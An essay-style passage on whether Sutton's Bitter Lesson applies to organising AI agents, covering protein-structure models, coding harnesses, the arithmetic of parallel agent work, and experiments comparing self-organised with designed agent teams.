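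Much of AlphaFold 2's design comes from biology and geometry. It compares a protein's sequence with those of its evolutionary relatives, because two positions that tend to mutate together are often in contact. It updates its estimates of the relations between amino acids in groups of three, since the distances between three points must be consistent. In the part that builds the final shape, rotating the input frame rotates the result without changing its shape. Training also penalises impossible bonds and overlapping atoms. The network learned the rest from the roughly 170,000 structures that had been determined by experiment.

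Several groups have since tried to remove parts of this design:

- **ESMFold**, from Meta (2022), replaced the comparison of related sequences with a large language model trained on protein sequences. It was much faster, but less accurate. On the proteins from the 2020 test, it scored 0.68 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, against AlphaFold 2's 0.85.
- **AlphaFold 3**, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs (2024), dropped the special treatment of rotation and taught the network about it by showing it structures turned at random. It also relied less on related sequences. It kept the updates in groups of three.
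- **SimpleFold**, from Apple (2025), used only general-purpose transformer layers, of the kind found in language models, with up to 3 billion parameters. It came close to AlphaFold 2 on some tests and fell clearly short on harder ones.

The trend supports Sutton, but SimpleFold is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of its roughly 9 million training structures were predictions by earlier models, including AlphaFold 2, so the data reintroduced the biological knowledge that SimpleFold's designers had left out of the network.

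Protein models also cannot generate verified training examples through more computation, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself. Each new structure has to be determined in a laboratory, which may take months. Built-in geometry stands in for the missing data, which fits Danilo Rezende's view that the lesson is weaker where people can state their knowledge exactly. Even exact knowledge can lose its value, though, as when AlphaFold 3 did without built-in rotational symmetry. In Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's experiments on molecular forces, however, the advantage of built-in symmetry grew with scale.

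### Prompts, pipelines and coding harnesses

The closest precedent for a hand-written agent organisation is the rest of the harness. Developers have written a lot of harness code since 2022, and newer models have made some of it useless.

The simplest example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means telling a model to think step by step. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin et al., 2025) reviewed over 100 papers, tested 14 models, and found large benefits mainly in mathematics and logic. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick et al., 2025) compared older models with reasoning models, which are trained to think before answering. It tested each model on 198 hard science questions, 25 times each, either demanding an immediate answer or asking the model to think step by step.

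| Model | Type | Change in average score with "think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | Older | +13.5% |
| Sonnet 3.5 | Older | +11.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Older | +4.4% (not statistically significant) |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | +3.1% |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | +2.9% |
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | Reasoning | −3.3% |

The reasoning models took 20 to 80% longer when told to think step by step. Meincke and colleagues tested a one-line prompt, so their results are weak evidence about long chains of prompts, and all these models are now old. People discovered that step-by-step thinking helped and wrote it into prompts, and companies then trained models to do it without being asked. Hand-written rules for dividing work among agents could follow the same path, becoming obsolete because models have learned to do what the rules describe.

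Retrieval pipelines, which search a collection of documents and give the model the relevant passages, offer weaker evidence. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, told the Latent Space podcast in May 2025 that early versions had used such a pipeline to find relevant code. He said that letting the model search for itself with ordinary commands worked much better, though he based this judgement mostly on impressions. The search commands were still old, hand-written tools, but the model, rather than the developers, now decided when to search and for what.

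There is better data on coding harnesses. In 2024, researchers at Princeton built SWE-agent, which gave a model commands designed for viewing and editing files. With GPT-4 Turbo, it fixed 18% of 300 real software faults, compared with 11% when the model had only an ordinary command line. Later that year, another group built Agentless, which used more hand-written structure. The model no longer chose what to do next, but followed a fixed sequence of locating the fault, repairing it and checking the repair. Agentless fixed 32% of the same faults with the newer GPT-4o, more than the open-source agents of the time.

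By mid-2025 a minimal harness had become good enough to compete, which it had not been a year earlier. SWE-agent's developers released a version of about 100 lines, with no special commands, and reported that it fixed 65% of faults with the model Claude Sonnet 4. They explained that better models no longer needed most of the earlier interface. The 65% comes from a different set of faults, so the rise from 32% overstates the progress, and nearly all of that progress came from the model.

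Harnesses still mattered for harder tasks in 2026. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, reported in February that changing only the harness had raised its coding agent's score from 52.8% to 66.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The changes included making the agent check its work before finishing and warning it when it kept editing the same file. The developers expected better models to make such guardrails unnecessary. The stop-and-report rule in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, by contrast, did little for command-line tasks, so the value of a harness depends heavily on which weakness it corrects. Each new model removes some of those weaknesses, and developers then give it longer tasks that expose others.

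### Whether human design only moved elsewhere

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that deep learning still relied on human work, which had moved to designing the network's architecture, choosing the training procedure and labelling the data. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to leave this work out of the account. His example was a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it that a network mistook for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake because they know that stop signs are red. Engineers could build in a way to recognise colours under different lighting, or they could collect and label enough pictures for a network to learn it. Brooks counted both as putting in human knowledge.

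Shimon Whiteson, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, made a related argument on Twitter that month. Whiteson accepted that researchers had discarded many attempts to build in human knowledge, but pointed out that the systems that beat those attempts also contained many human inventions, such as convolution. On this view, people will always build something in, and the useful question is what and how.

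The best reply to both is that only some human work can be reused. A rule about rooks helps one chess program, while a better way to train networks helps with chess, speech and proteins, and becomes more valuable as computers get faster. Sutton draws a similar distinction between discoveries and the methods for making them, but it doesn't divide the cases cleanly. Convolution is an assumption about space, which Sutton lists among the things to leave out, yet his essay credits modern vision systems with using convolution.

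A commenter on Brooks's post suggested a more practical test, which is whether built-in knowledge rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. This test works well for agents. A rule that two agents may not claim the same task at once, like the file lock in Claude Code, prevents a common error and still allows almost any division of labour. A rule that the third agent always tests the login page fails the test because it excludes every plan in which the login page doesn't matter.

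Brooks also complained about cost. He cited reports that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was lengthening from one year to twenty, and warned that chips designed for particular networks would lock in existing solutions. His forecast now looks too pessimistic. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of computation a dollar buys still doubles in less than two years. The same few kinds of chip also train networks for text, images and proteins. But specialised chips account for much of the improvement in computation per dollar, so he was right that human ingenuity would go into designing hardware. He was also right that the cost would push the largest experiments out of university departments.

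### Whether Sutton picked the winners

Four cases chosen after the fact can't show how often general methods win. *the bitter lesson six years on* holds that the lesson can be recognised only in hindsight, when one paper makes a decade of handcrafted work obsolete. Nobody tells a similar story about the times a general method failed and researchers went back to their earlier methods.

*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025), a reply to Mollick's essay on organisations, points out that success is also easy to measure in all four fields. A chess game has a winner, and a transcript either contains the right words or doesn't. Most organisations struggle to define their objectives, and when they adopt numerical targets, people learn to game them. The newer successes are also in work that is easy to check, since mathematicians can check a proof and a software fault comes with tests. None of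 these cases is evidence about work that lacks such a check, which includes much of what a company might give to a team of agents.

A fairer test would choose the field before looking at the results. *Learning the Bitter Lesson* (Yousefi and Collins, 2024) partly does this by using language models to rate the abstracts of 20 years of papers from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. The ratings showed a growing preference for general, computation-heavy methods, and papers closer to this approach tended to receive more citations. The study avoids Sutton's selection of cases, but it measures what researchers publish and cite, which partly reflects fashion.

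### Measuring how much new algorithms depend on scale

If Brooks and Whiteson are right that human invention drives progress, researchers should be able to say how much of that progress came from new algorithms. By an earlier estimate, developers in 2023 needed 22,000 times less computation than in 2012 to train a language model to the same result. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where this improvement came from in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

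They measured each improvement by how much computation it saves. If a new algorithm reaches with computation $C/f$ the result that the old one reaches with $C$, its gain is $f$. Suppose that the old algorithm's error, above a floor that neither can get below, falls as $aC^{-\alpha}$ and the new one's as $bC^{-\beta}$. Setting $b(C/f)^{-\beta}$ equal to $aC^{-\alpha}$ gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

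If the two exponents are equal, the gain is the same on a student's laptop as in a data centre. If $\beta$ is larger, the gain grows with computation. The measurements for the most important case below imply that $\alpha/\beta$ is about 0.7, at which every tenfold increase in computation doubles the gain.

In tests on small models, most refinements since 2017 saved less than a factor of 2 each, and the saving did not depend on scale. The savings also overlapped. The separate gains since 2012 multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together gave only 7.9.

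One change behaved differently. In 2017, researchers began to replace the LSTM, a network that reads text one word after another and carries a memory forward, with the transformer, which can relate all the words in a passage to each other directly. For an easy target, the full modern transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM, and for a harder one 29 times less. Gundlach and colleagues then extended these curves to the scale of 2023:

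| Source of the gain since 2012 | Factor at 2023 scale | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Improvements that do not depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The product of the factors matches the total, apart from rounding, so about 88% of the gain comes from two changes whose value depends on scale. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000. The difference could come from better data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test, or from errors in their curves. For someone training with only $10^{16}$ operations, they estimate that the whole gain from algorithms is perhaps 20 times, less than the 32 times that Moore's law would give over ten years.

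The extrapolation is the weak point, because their largest model had 29 million parameters and getting from there to 2023 means extrapolating over several powers of ten. They also compared the transformer with only one plain kind of LSTM, which nobody has tuned at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites research from 2025 as showing "conclusively" that algorithmic progress has favoured large scales. These experiments alone can't support a claim that strong, though they do directly show the gap widening as the target gets harder.

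These results partly support both sides. People invented the transformer, as Brooks and Whiteson would stress, but most of its value appeared only when companies spent far more on computation, as Sutton would expect. The many small refinements, which look more like ordinary craftsmanship, contributed little.

They also make small experiments harder to trust. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an algorithm could do worse than its rivals at small scale but better at large scale, and a laboratory that tested only at small scale would discard it. They mention agent harnesses as another area where gains might depend on scale, but did not study them. A test with five agents on short tasks could miss the benefits of an arrangement that helps only with a thousand agents and weeks of work, or could favour one that breaks down long before that scale.

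## What theory says about dividing work among agents

Some limits on a group of 10,000 agents follow from arithmetic, so they can be calculated without running the group. They apply whether people, the agents or a training process organise the work.

### Repeated attempts

The simplest use of many agents is to give them all the same problem and keep any correct answer. If each attempt independently succeeds 1% of the time, the earlier formula, $1-(1-p)^n$, gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in about 300.

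But the verifier has to be very accurate. Suppose a check accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in a hundred. If only 1% of attempts are right, about half the answers that pass will be wrong. A large test suite can be more accurate. *Cursor Agent Swarms*, a set of notes on an experiment by the coding company Cursor, points out that the program in the experiment, the database SQLite, has a giant test suite, and that most real work has nothing comparable.

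The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because copies of one model share the same gaps in knowledge. Suppose that half of a set of problems are beyond the model however often it tries, and that each attempt at the other half succeeds 2% of the time. A single attempt still succeeds 1% of the time on average, but many attempts do much worse than the formula predicts:

| Attempts | Every problem has a 1% chance | Half have a 2% chance, half have none |
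|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

The difference between the two columns would be hard to detect in a trial with ten agents. A thousand agents would reach the ceiling, and adding more copies would not raise it. Exceeding it requires a better model, new information, or dividing the work so that one agent's result helps another.

### The longest chain

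Dividing a job can save time only where parts of it can run side by side. If the whole job takes $W$ hours of work and its critical path takes $L$ hours, then $n$ equally fast agents need at least

$$T_n \ge \max\left(\frac{W}{n},\, L\right)$$

With 1,000 hours of work and a 50-hour chain, 20 agents have a floor of 50 hours, and so do 10,000.

The extra agents can still help a little, because 20 agents reach the floor only if none of them is ever idle. If no agent sits idle while a step is ready to start, then whenever an agent is idle, every ready step is already in progress and the longest remaining chain is getting shorter. This can last at most $L$ hours, so the whole job takes at most $L + (W-L)/n$ hours. Twenty agents therefore need between 50 and 97.5 hours, 100 agents between 50 and 59.5, and 10,000 agents almost exactly 50. Beyond that point, only a faster model or a plan with a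 shorter chain will help.

Shared resources can create a new chain. If the agents split the job into 2,000 pieces and a coordinator needs three minutes to merge each one, merging alone takes 100 hours, twice the original minimum. *work is work* (2024) describes the same problem in companies, where people wait for code reviews and for access to shared files. The waiting grows faster than the team, until the delays a new member causes outweigh the work they add.

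### Communication and shared workspaces

A group of $n$ agents contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 10 agents make 45 pairs and 10,000 make about 50 million. If every agent had to keep every other agent informed, a large group would use most of its computation on messages.

Agents that share a workspace don't need to communicate in pairs. Each agent reads from and writes to one place, such as a code repository or a task list, so 10,000 agents need only 10,000 connections. But this helps only if each agent reads a small part of the workspace. If every agent writes a 200-token note and reads everyone else's, the group reads about 20 billion tokens, compared with 40 million if each agent reads only 20 relevant notes.

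Ants coordinate without deciding what to read. An ant that finds food leaves a chemical trail on its way home, and other ants follow the trail and strengthen it. Ants on a short route return sooner, so the scent there builds up faster, while unused trails evaporate. The biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé named this kind of coordination stigmergy in 1959, after watching termites build. A worker responds to traces that earlier work left in its surroundings, and needs no message from other workers. A failing test can serve as such a trace for software agents, since any agent that finds it can see what needs fixing.

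Trails can also trap a colony on a longer route. In experiments with Argentine ants in the 1980s, researchers offered a long route to food and added a shorter one once the trail was established, but the ants mostly stayed on the long route. Agents that all read the same promising early note could get stuck in the same way. Scent evaporates on its own, but someone has to arrange for old notes to expire.

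Classical swarm research studied groups of insects, simulated creatures and simple robots whose members all follow one local rule. *Waggle* (2026) applies this idea to language models by training a single local rule for the whole swarm. Robustness also carries over to language models, at least in a game. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) tested a swarm with no central agent on crafting an iron pickaxe, with each agent unavailable 90% of the time. Twelve agents earned an average reward of about 33, and three earned 19. The formula for repeated attempts explains much of this difference. If agents drop out independently, at least one of twelve is working 72% of the time, compared with 27% for three.

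Other results carry over less well to language models. Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, simulated swarms that fought each other, searched an area while losing members, and chased scattering targets. Performance followed simple mathematical functions with sharp break points between success and failure. These functions relate the number of agents to their speed, their sensor or weapon range, and the rate at which they are lost, and nobody has established equivalents for language models. Adding another copy of a model to read the same file may reveal nothing new, whereas an added drone sees ground that the others have not covered. In some of these simulations, better path planning also changed how performance scaled, so adding agents was no substitute for planning. Unlike an ant, which cannot hold a plan for its whole colony,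 a language model can hold one for a fairly large job, which weakens the case for doing without a planner.

### Simulating agents on a graph of tasks

The critical path formula only works for a job whose steps are known beforehand, but in research, each result suggests what to try next. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) models this kind of work as a graph in which finishing one step makes others possible.

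A typical graph has about 723 steps in 17 layers. The first layer holds only a starting point, such as a standard recipe for training a model. Every later step is a variant of a step in the layer above, and some also merge ideas from other steps. Steps take longer in deeper layers, from 1 unit of time at the start to 10 in the last layer. A step's value is its best parent's value plus a random change with a standard deviation of 1. The average change falls from +1 at the start to −0.5 in the last layer, so about five in six early variants improve on their best parent, compared with about one in three in the last layer.

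Chai scores a run by its coverage (the share of steps finished) and by the best value found. In what Chai calls a standard swarm, a coordinator adds an agent whenever a current agent has no steps left that it can start, and gives the new agent a step whose prerequisites are finished.

The published settings give a rough estimate of how far such a swarm could scale, ignoring random variation and time spent on coordination. A single agent would need about 3,000 units of time to finish all the work, and any chain from the first layer to the last takes 93.5 units. The lower bound on finishing time therefore stops falling at a little over 30 agents. Four agents are well below that number and should finish at least 3.6 times as fast as one.

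With unlimited agents, a swarm could finish about half of all steps after 15 units, because most steps lie in the upper layers. But the best recipe typically lies 94% of the way down, behind a chain that takes about 84 units. A very large swarm would therefore look productive early but still have to wait for its best result. One agent could follow that chain just as quickly if it knew which branch to take, so the swarm's advantage is that it can try many branches at once when the right one is unknown.

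Chai also covers recursive and adaptive swarms, and concludes that under suitable conditions simulation can roughly estimate a swarm's best structure and its scaling law. In general, an agent in a recursive swarm can split its part of the work again and start its own agents. Cursor's *Agent swarms and model economics* describes a working swarm in which planner agents divide a goal, worker agents carry out the pieces, and the tree of agents grows to fit the task. If every planner has only ten direct subordinates, four levels of delegation reach 10,000 workers. However, a discovery may have to pass through eight handovers to reach a worker in another branch. If the summary at each handover keeps 90% of the useful detail, about 43% reaches that worker.

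A swarm also has reason to adapt its size because the layers in Chai's graphs vary in width. The second layer has roughly 50 steps, the widest nearly 90, and the last a handful. A team of fixed size would have too few agents for the broad part of the search or too many near the end.

These results depend on the graph. Chai fitted its branching pattern to two real searches by AI systems, one for a way to train language models and the other for a way to train image generators. Both were research tasks with a measurable score, so the results may not apply well to writing a report or running a company. The real graphs also record what those systems chose to try, and a differently organised group might have explored a different graph. The simulation fixes the steps in advance, so it leaves out the mistakes a real planner can make, such as dividing a job badly or giving two workers incompatible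 instructions. People used to do this planning by hand.

### The argument for one agent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, argues that in the limit a team has "zero alpha" over a single agent, whatever the task. Alpha is an investor's word for an edge over the market. He regards a clever multi-agent framework as an awkward attempt to hard-code something that training could better build into a single agent. On this view, the framework is the kind of hand-made structure that, according to the Bitter Lesson, researchers should leave out.

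One agent with enough memory and time could play every member of a team in turn, passing itself the same messages, and so produce whatever the team produced. It could also do things the team cannot, such as use a detail that no member thought worth reporting. Because its options include all of the team's, its best option is at least as good as the team's best.

This requires the single agent to have as much computation as the whole team, keep everything in view, face no deadline, and have learned to use its options well. Existing models don't fully meet any of these conditions. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* showed that a model may be able to perform every step of a procedure and still be unable to represent the whole procedure.

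Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied that this is one of many things that are true in the limit and false in practice. A team that uses more computation can beat a more efficient single agent that uses less. But he accepted that the better the agents are relative to the task, the more unified a solution one wants. By this rule, a team that helps with a hard job today may become unnecessary for that job as agents improve, but teams may then help with harder jobs.

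In *Multi-Agents Are Out, PID Controllers Are In*, the software developer Tim Kellogg makes a practical version of the argument. He criticises teams in which each agent has a fixed role, because developers respond to harder problems by adding agents and detail to the workflow, which makes the system more complicated. He recommends a loop that plans, acts and verifies, which he loosely compares to the controllers that keep aircraft and power plants stable. He says developers should improve one of those steps, for instance by using a better model to plan or adding tests to verify. He expected the steps to merge into one agent as models improved, and gave Claude Code as an example. Claude Code has since gained the agent teams that Anthropic describes.

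Kellogg makes an exception when there is too much work for one agent. For example, several agents might each fix a different bug while a coordinator assigns tasks and merges the code. His distinction between harder work and more work is useful, though large research problems often involve both.

Yudkowsky's charge of hard-coding applies to frameworks that people write, but has less force against a model that has learned when to start other agents. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) cites the decline of elaborate prompts, as supporters of single agents do, but argues that models trained to create and coordinate other agents will replace hard-coded roles. If 10,000 copies of such a model share the same weights and memory, they could count as one agent or many, so part of the disagreement is about terminology.

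### Limits on context, time and variety

A model can take in only as much text at once as fits in its context window. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, argues in *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* that this limits what a single agent can do. An agent that surveys a hundred companies fills its window and has to summarise what it has read, which loses information and makes its later reasoning worse.

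Long contexts are also expensive. An agent normally processes its whole transcript again at every turn. If each of $m$ turns adds $s$ tokens, the total is

$$s\,\frac{m(m+1)}{2}$$

Ten agents that each take a tenth of the turns process roughly a tenth as many tokens in total as one agent taking all the turns. For an audit of 512 source files containing about 2.4 million tokens, Doubleword, a company that sells AI computing, projected that a single long-context agent would process about 300 million tokens, and measured 5.6 million for its swarm. Doubleword has a commercial interest in the comparison, but its projection is plausible because reading the files in about 250 equal turns would give the same total.

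One agent could get most of this saving by itself. It could audit a few files, save its findings, clear its context and start on the next few. The limit on context is therefore a reason to divide the text, but not necessarily to use several agents. Dividing the text can also hide a fault that arises from two distant files. Two agents that each read one of the files may both miss it, and so may a single agent that no longer has the first file in its context when it reads the second. On sequential reasoning tasks, where each step builds on the last, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* found that every team design did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent.

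A stronger argument for a team is that it can finish sooner. One agent that takes on 20 roles in turn needs all 1,000 hours of the earlier example, while 20 agents might finish in under 100. A developer can easily rent 20 copies of a model, but not one copy that runs 20 times as fast. Kalzumeus Software's *Multiagent coding is the future* (2026) describes a programmer who spent too much of the day waiting for a single agent and switched to a tool that runs from two to more than a hundred.

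Running agents in parallel can save time but uses more computation. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, quotes an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord in which four agents needed about twice as many tokens as one to reach the same performance, but could in theory do so in half the time. Ten times as many agents achieved only as much as one agent with three to five times as many tokens, a loss that economists also include in models of research effort. Parallel work also requires a good way to split the job. *Agents running in parallel get there faster* notes that finding one is hard for human managers, especially with large numbers of engineers, and for agents too.

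The last possible advantage is variety. Epoch AI argues that several agents can test different strategies on a complex problem, where it is hard to predict which steps will lead to a solution. In Chai's graphs, where results are scored on a scale up to 1, the best result in a typical graph is about 0.83, and roughly one graph in six contains a result of at least 0.95. Four agents that each fully explored a separate graph would have a 52% chance of finding such a result, and sixteen would have a 95% chance. A single agent could explore the same graphs one after another, but its first attempt might influence the rest unless it cleared its context each time.

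Copies of one model may not take separate directions, however. When agents estimate a quantity and average their answers, the effect of shared errors is easy to calculate. If the errors of any two agents have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ agents are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, ten agents are worth 3.6, and 10,000 are worth 5. Adding copies cannot push the number any higher. Different models, different evidence or different instructions might, if they make the agents' errors less alike.

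## Experiments comparing self-organised with designed teams

Testing whether agents should choose their own roles requires running the same model on the same tasks under different rules. Dochkina reports doing this in more than 25,000 task runs, with 8 models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. Dochkina tried eight protocols but gives results for only the four introduced earlier (Coordinator, Sequential, Broadcast and Shared), and leaves the other four, which imitate biological processes, to a later paper.

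### Fixed order, free roles

The tasks were invented office work at four levels of difficulty. Level 1 tasks, such as reviewing the security of an API, stay within one field and take three to five steps. Level 2 tasks combine two fields. Level 3 tasks, such as planning a company's move to a network that trusts no device by default, cover at least three fields and take 10 to 20 interdependent steps. Level 4 tasks have no single right answer. They add missing information and conflicting interests, for example when the chief executive, the lawyers and the finance chief want the same resources.

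A separate language model marked each answer from 1 to 4 for accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for practical use. The quality score $Q$ is the sum of the four marks divided by 16:

$$Q = \frac{s_{\text{acc}} + s_{\text{comp}} + s_{\text{coh}} + s_{\text{act}}}{16}$$

An answer with the lowest mark on every criterion therefore still scores 0.25. Nobody carried out the plans, and no human marked them. Dochkina acknowledges that a model judge may be biased, for example towards long answers.

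Suppose 16 agents have to write the network plan. Under Coordinator, one agent assigns all the roles. Under Broadcast, four agents might announce that they will be the security architect, see the clash, and all switch at once. Under Shared, the same four agents would start work without knowing about the clash, because they see only the roles from earlier tasks.

Under Sequential, the first agent picks a role, perhaps designing how staff log in, and finishes its part. The second agent reads that part, sees that it doesn't cover the old servers, and takes them on. The sixteenth agent reads 15 finished contributions and can fill a gap or decide it has nothing to add. Dochkina compares this to a sports draft, in which each team picks a player knowing all the earlier picks.

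| Protocol | Pilot: 8 agents, GPT-4.1-mini, levels 3 and 4 | Later test: 16 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6, level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Coordinator | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Broadcast | 0.510 | not reported |
| Shared | 0.503 | not reported |

The paper's two headline figures come from different comparisons. In the pilot, Sequential scored 44% higher than Shared, the most autonomous protocol, with average marks from the judge of 2.9 and 2.0 out of 4. In the later test, Sequential scored 14% higher than Coordinator, with averages of 3.5 and 3.1. Two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, also did about 12% better under Sequential than under Coordinator.

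Dochkina attributes the result to what each agent knows. Finished work is a better guide than an announcement that may change, a record of old tasks that may not apply, or a plan that depends on one agent's judgement. This explanation is convincing, but it weakens the evidence for letting agents choose their roles. Unlike Coordinator, Sequential lets agents both choose their roles and read each other's finished work, so either change could have produced the 14% difference. The extra reading also uses tokens. If no agent abstains, 16 agents in sequence read 120 earlier contributions in total.

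A test that separated the effect of choosing roles from the effect of seeing finished work would give agents fixed roles in a fixed order, as ChatDev does, and compare that with Sequential. None of the four reported protocols works this way. The closest evidence is a smaller test in which eight agents either chose their roles or had fixed ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed roles, a gain of 3.5% from free choice. GLM-5 scored 0.519 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed roles, a loss of 9.6%. The set-ups differ, but the results suggest that much of Sequential's advantage comes from seeing finished work.

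### Weaker models, invented roles and 256 agents

Dochkina concludes from the smaller test that self-organisation works only above a threshold of ability, and that weaker models do better under rigid structure. A model needs to judge its own competence, reason over many steps and follow the protocol exactly. This is plausible, but the threshold is hard to locate. GLM-5 falls below it in the test comparing free and fixed roles, yet Dochkina counts it among the strong models in the test where Sequential beat Coordinator. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, also did 13% better under Sequential than under Coordinator in the pilot. Weaker models seem able to choose a role well when they can see what the others have finished.

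Dochkina reports scores for Broadcast and Shared, the purest forms of self-organisation, only with GPT-4.1-mini. If self-organisation needs a strong model, full autonomy may have done poorly because this model was too weak for it.

The agents seldom settled into lasting jobs. Groups of 8 used 5,006 different role names across the experiments, and groups of 64 used 5,010. In ten level 3 tasks, 16 Claude agents used 115 roles. Dochkina argues that fixed roles copy a human limitation, since a person needs retraining to change jobs and a language model does not. But these figures count distinct names, so "migration security lead" and "security migration lead" would be two roles even if the agents did the same work.

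Claude agents declined to take part 8.6% of the time and GLM-5 agents 0.8%. Dochkina takes this as a sign that Claude is better at judging when it has nothing to add. But the paper also reports that weak models abstain too often and leave parts of the task undone, so a high abstention rate can be good or bad, depending on whether the agents that abstain had something to add.

The test with 256 agents used only level 1 tasks. Average quality was 0.964 with 64 agents and 0.967 with 256, a difference well within chance. About 45% of the agents in the largest group sat out, leaving roughly 140 to work on tasks of three to five steps. The result shows that adding agents need not lower quality. It can't show whether 256 agents would help with a job big enough to need them, partly because level 1 scores were already close to the maximum. Dochkina calls the scaling "sub-linear", but the paper puts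 the cost of 256 agents at 4.6 times that of 64, slightly more than the fourfold increase in agents. The practical advice is to spend on a better model before adding agents.

A sequence of 256 agents would also be slow, because each must wait for all the earlier ones. Dochkina suggests running them in batches. If 16 agents worked at once and the agents in each later batch of 16 read all the finished work, the longest chain would fall from 256 calls to 16, though agents in the same batch could again duplicate each other's work.

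The experiments only partly support the title *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*. They support dropping preassigned roles, at least for capable models, but not dropping structure. The most autonomous protocol came last, behind even the central coordinator. A person chose the winning protocol's fixed order, which determined what every agent knew when it started. The subtitle's claim that self-organising agents outperform "designed structures" also goes too far, since the main rival was an AI manager, not a structure designed by people.

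### Choosing where to look

Anthropic tested two ways of searching 15 open-source projects for security faults, a task close to the earlier example of a security audit (*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, 2026). In the first, people told independent agents which parts of the code to search. In the second, 45 agents received identical instructions and a shared forum, chose their own targets and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent decided which of these findings were real and new.

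With Claude Mythos Preview, the self-organised group found 266 faults using 27 million tokens, or about 10 per million. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 3 per million. But around half of the faults the group found were outside the core directories where Anthropic had sent the independent agents. Within those directories, the two methods seemed about equally efficient. The group's main advantage was that it could search elsewhere, where faults were easier to find.

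This still counts in favour of self-organisation, because people had drawn the boundary in the wrong place. The same thing went wrong in the imaginary audit, where nobody had assigned an agent to the badly written import routine. But the result doesn't show that the forum helped, because independent agents allowed to search anywhere might have found many of the same faults. The two methods had only 12 faults in common, so a company that could afford both would gain from running both.

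Anthropic found no such advantage when it asked groups of agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. One version of the instructions told the agents to form their own teams, another listed the teams to form (programming, artistic direction, play testing), and a third made one agent the chief executive. The choice made little difference, but all the games were bad, so the experiment provides little evidence about which organisation is better.

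The choice of model did matter. In groups of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by each keeping mostly to their own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes. In this respect, the newer models organised themselves better, even though the organisation chart had not improved.

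### Escaping the first idea

Agents that share a model often start from the same idea. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name. If such agents then discuss a problem, they may agree quickly because they started from the same idea, even if it is wrong. Working separately keeps agents from talking each other into errors, but also from correcting each other's mistakes.

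Lattimer and colleagues designed their mathematical prover around this problem. They use the term "idea basin" for a line of reasoning that agents settle into and do not leave, and they connect it with groupthink, the tendency of people in a close group to agree without examining the alternatives. The prover's agents first explore alternative approaches, which lets different ideas develop before the agents start to influence one another. In a later phase, a team checks each promising answer.

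Every arrangement used GPT-6.1 Sol and attempted the 23 hardest problems in a benchmark called ArXivMath. The phased organisation solved 18, compared with 13 for the team of four and 8 for the independent agents. With so few problems, luck could explain some of the differences. The evidence that the phased organisation is better than the team would be strongest if it solved all 13 of the team's problems and 5 more. Even then, a split of 5 to 0 in either direction would happen one time in 16 if the two were equally good. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the 10-problem gap between the phased organisation and the independent agents, for which the same test gives a probability of at most about 4%, whichever problems both solved.

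Cai, Ziakas and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) measured idea basins more directly in *Fork-and-Flush*. They ran one agent eight separate times on the same problem, from the same starting point. The final scores ranged from 68 to 100, and the weaker runs did not catch up even with much more computation. To see why, they used a language model to pick the two most similar solutions from groups of three, and drew a map of the solutions from its choices. Each run tended to stay in one region of the map, improving on its early idea.

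Their remedy starts four copies of the agent from nothing and continues with only the one that scores best. After a third of the budget, and again after two-thirds, four new copies take over its files with an empty chat history. They explore for a while, and the best of them continues. The new copies can use everything the agent has built, but they don't see the past reasoning that would lead them back to the same idea.

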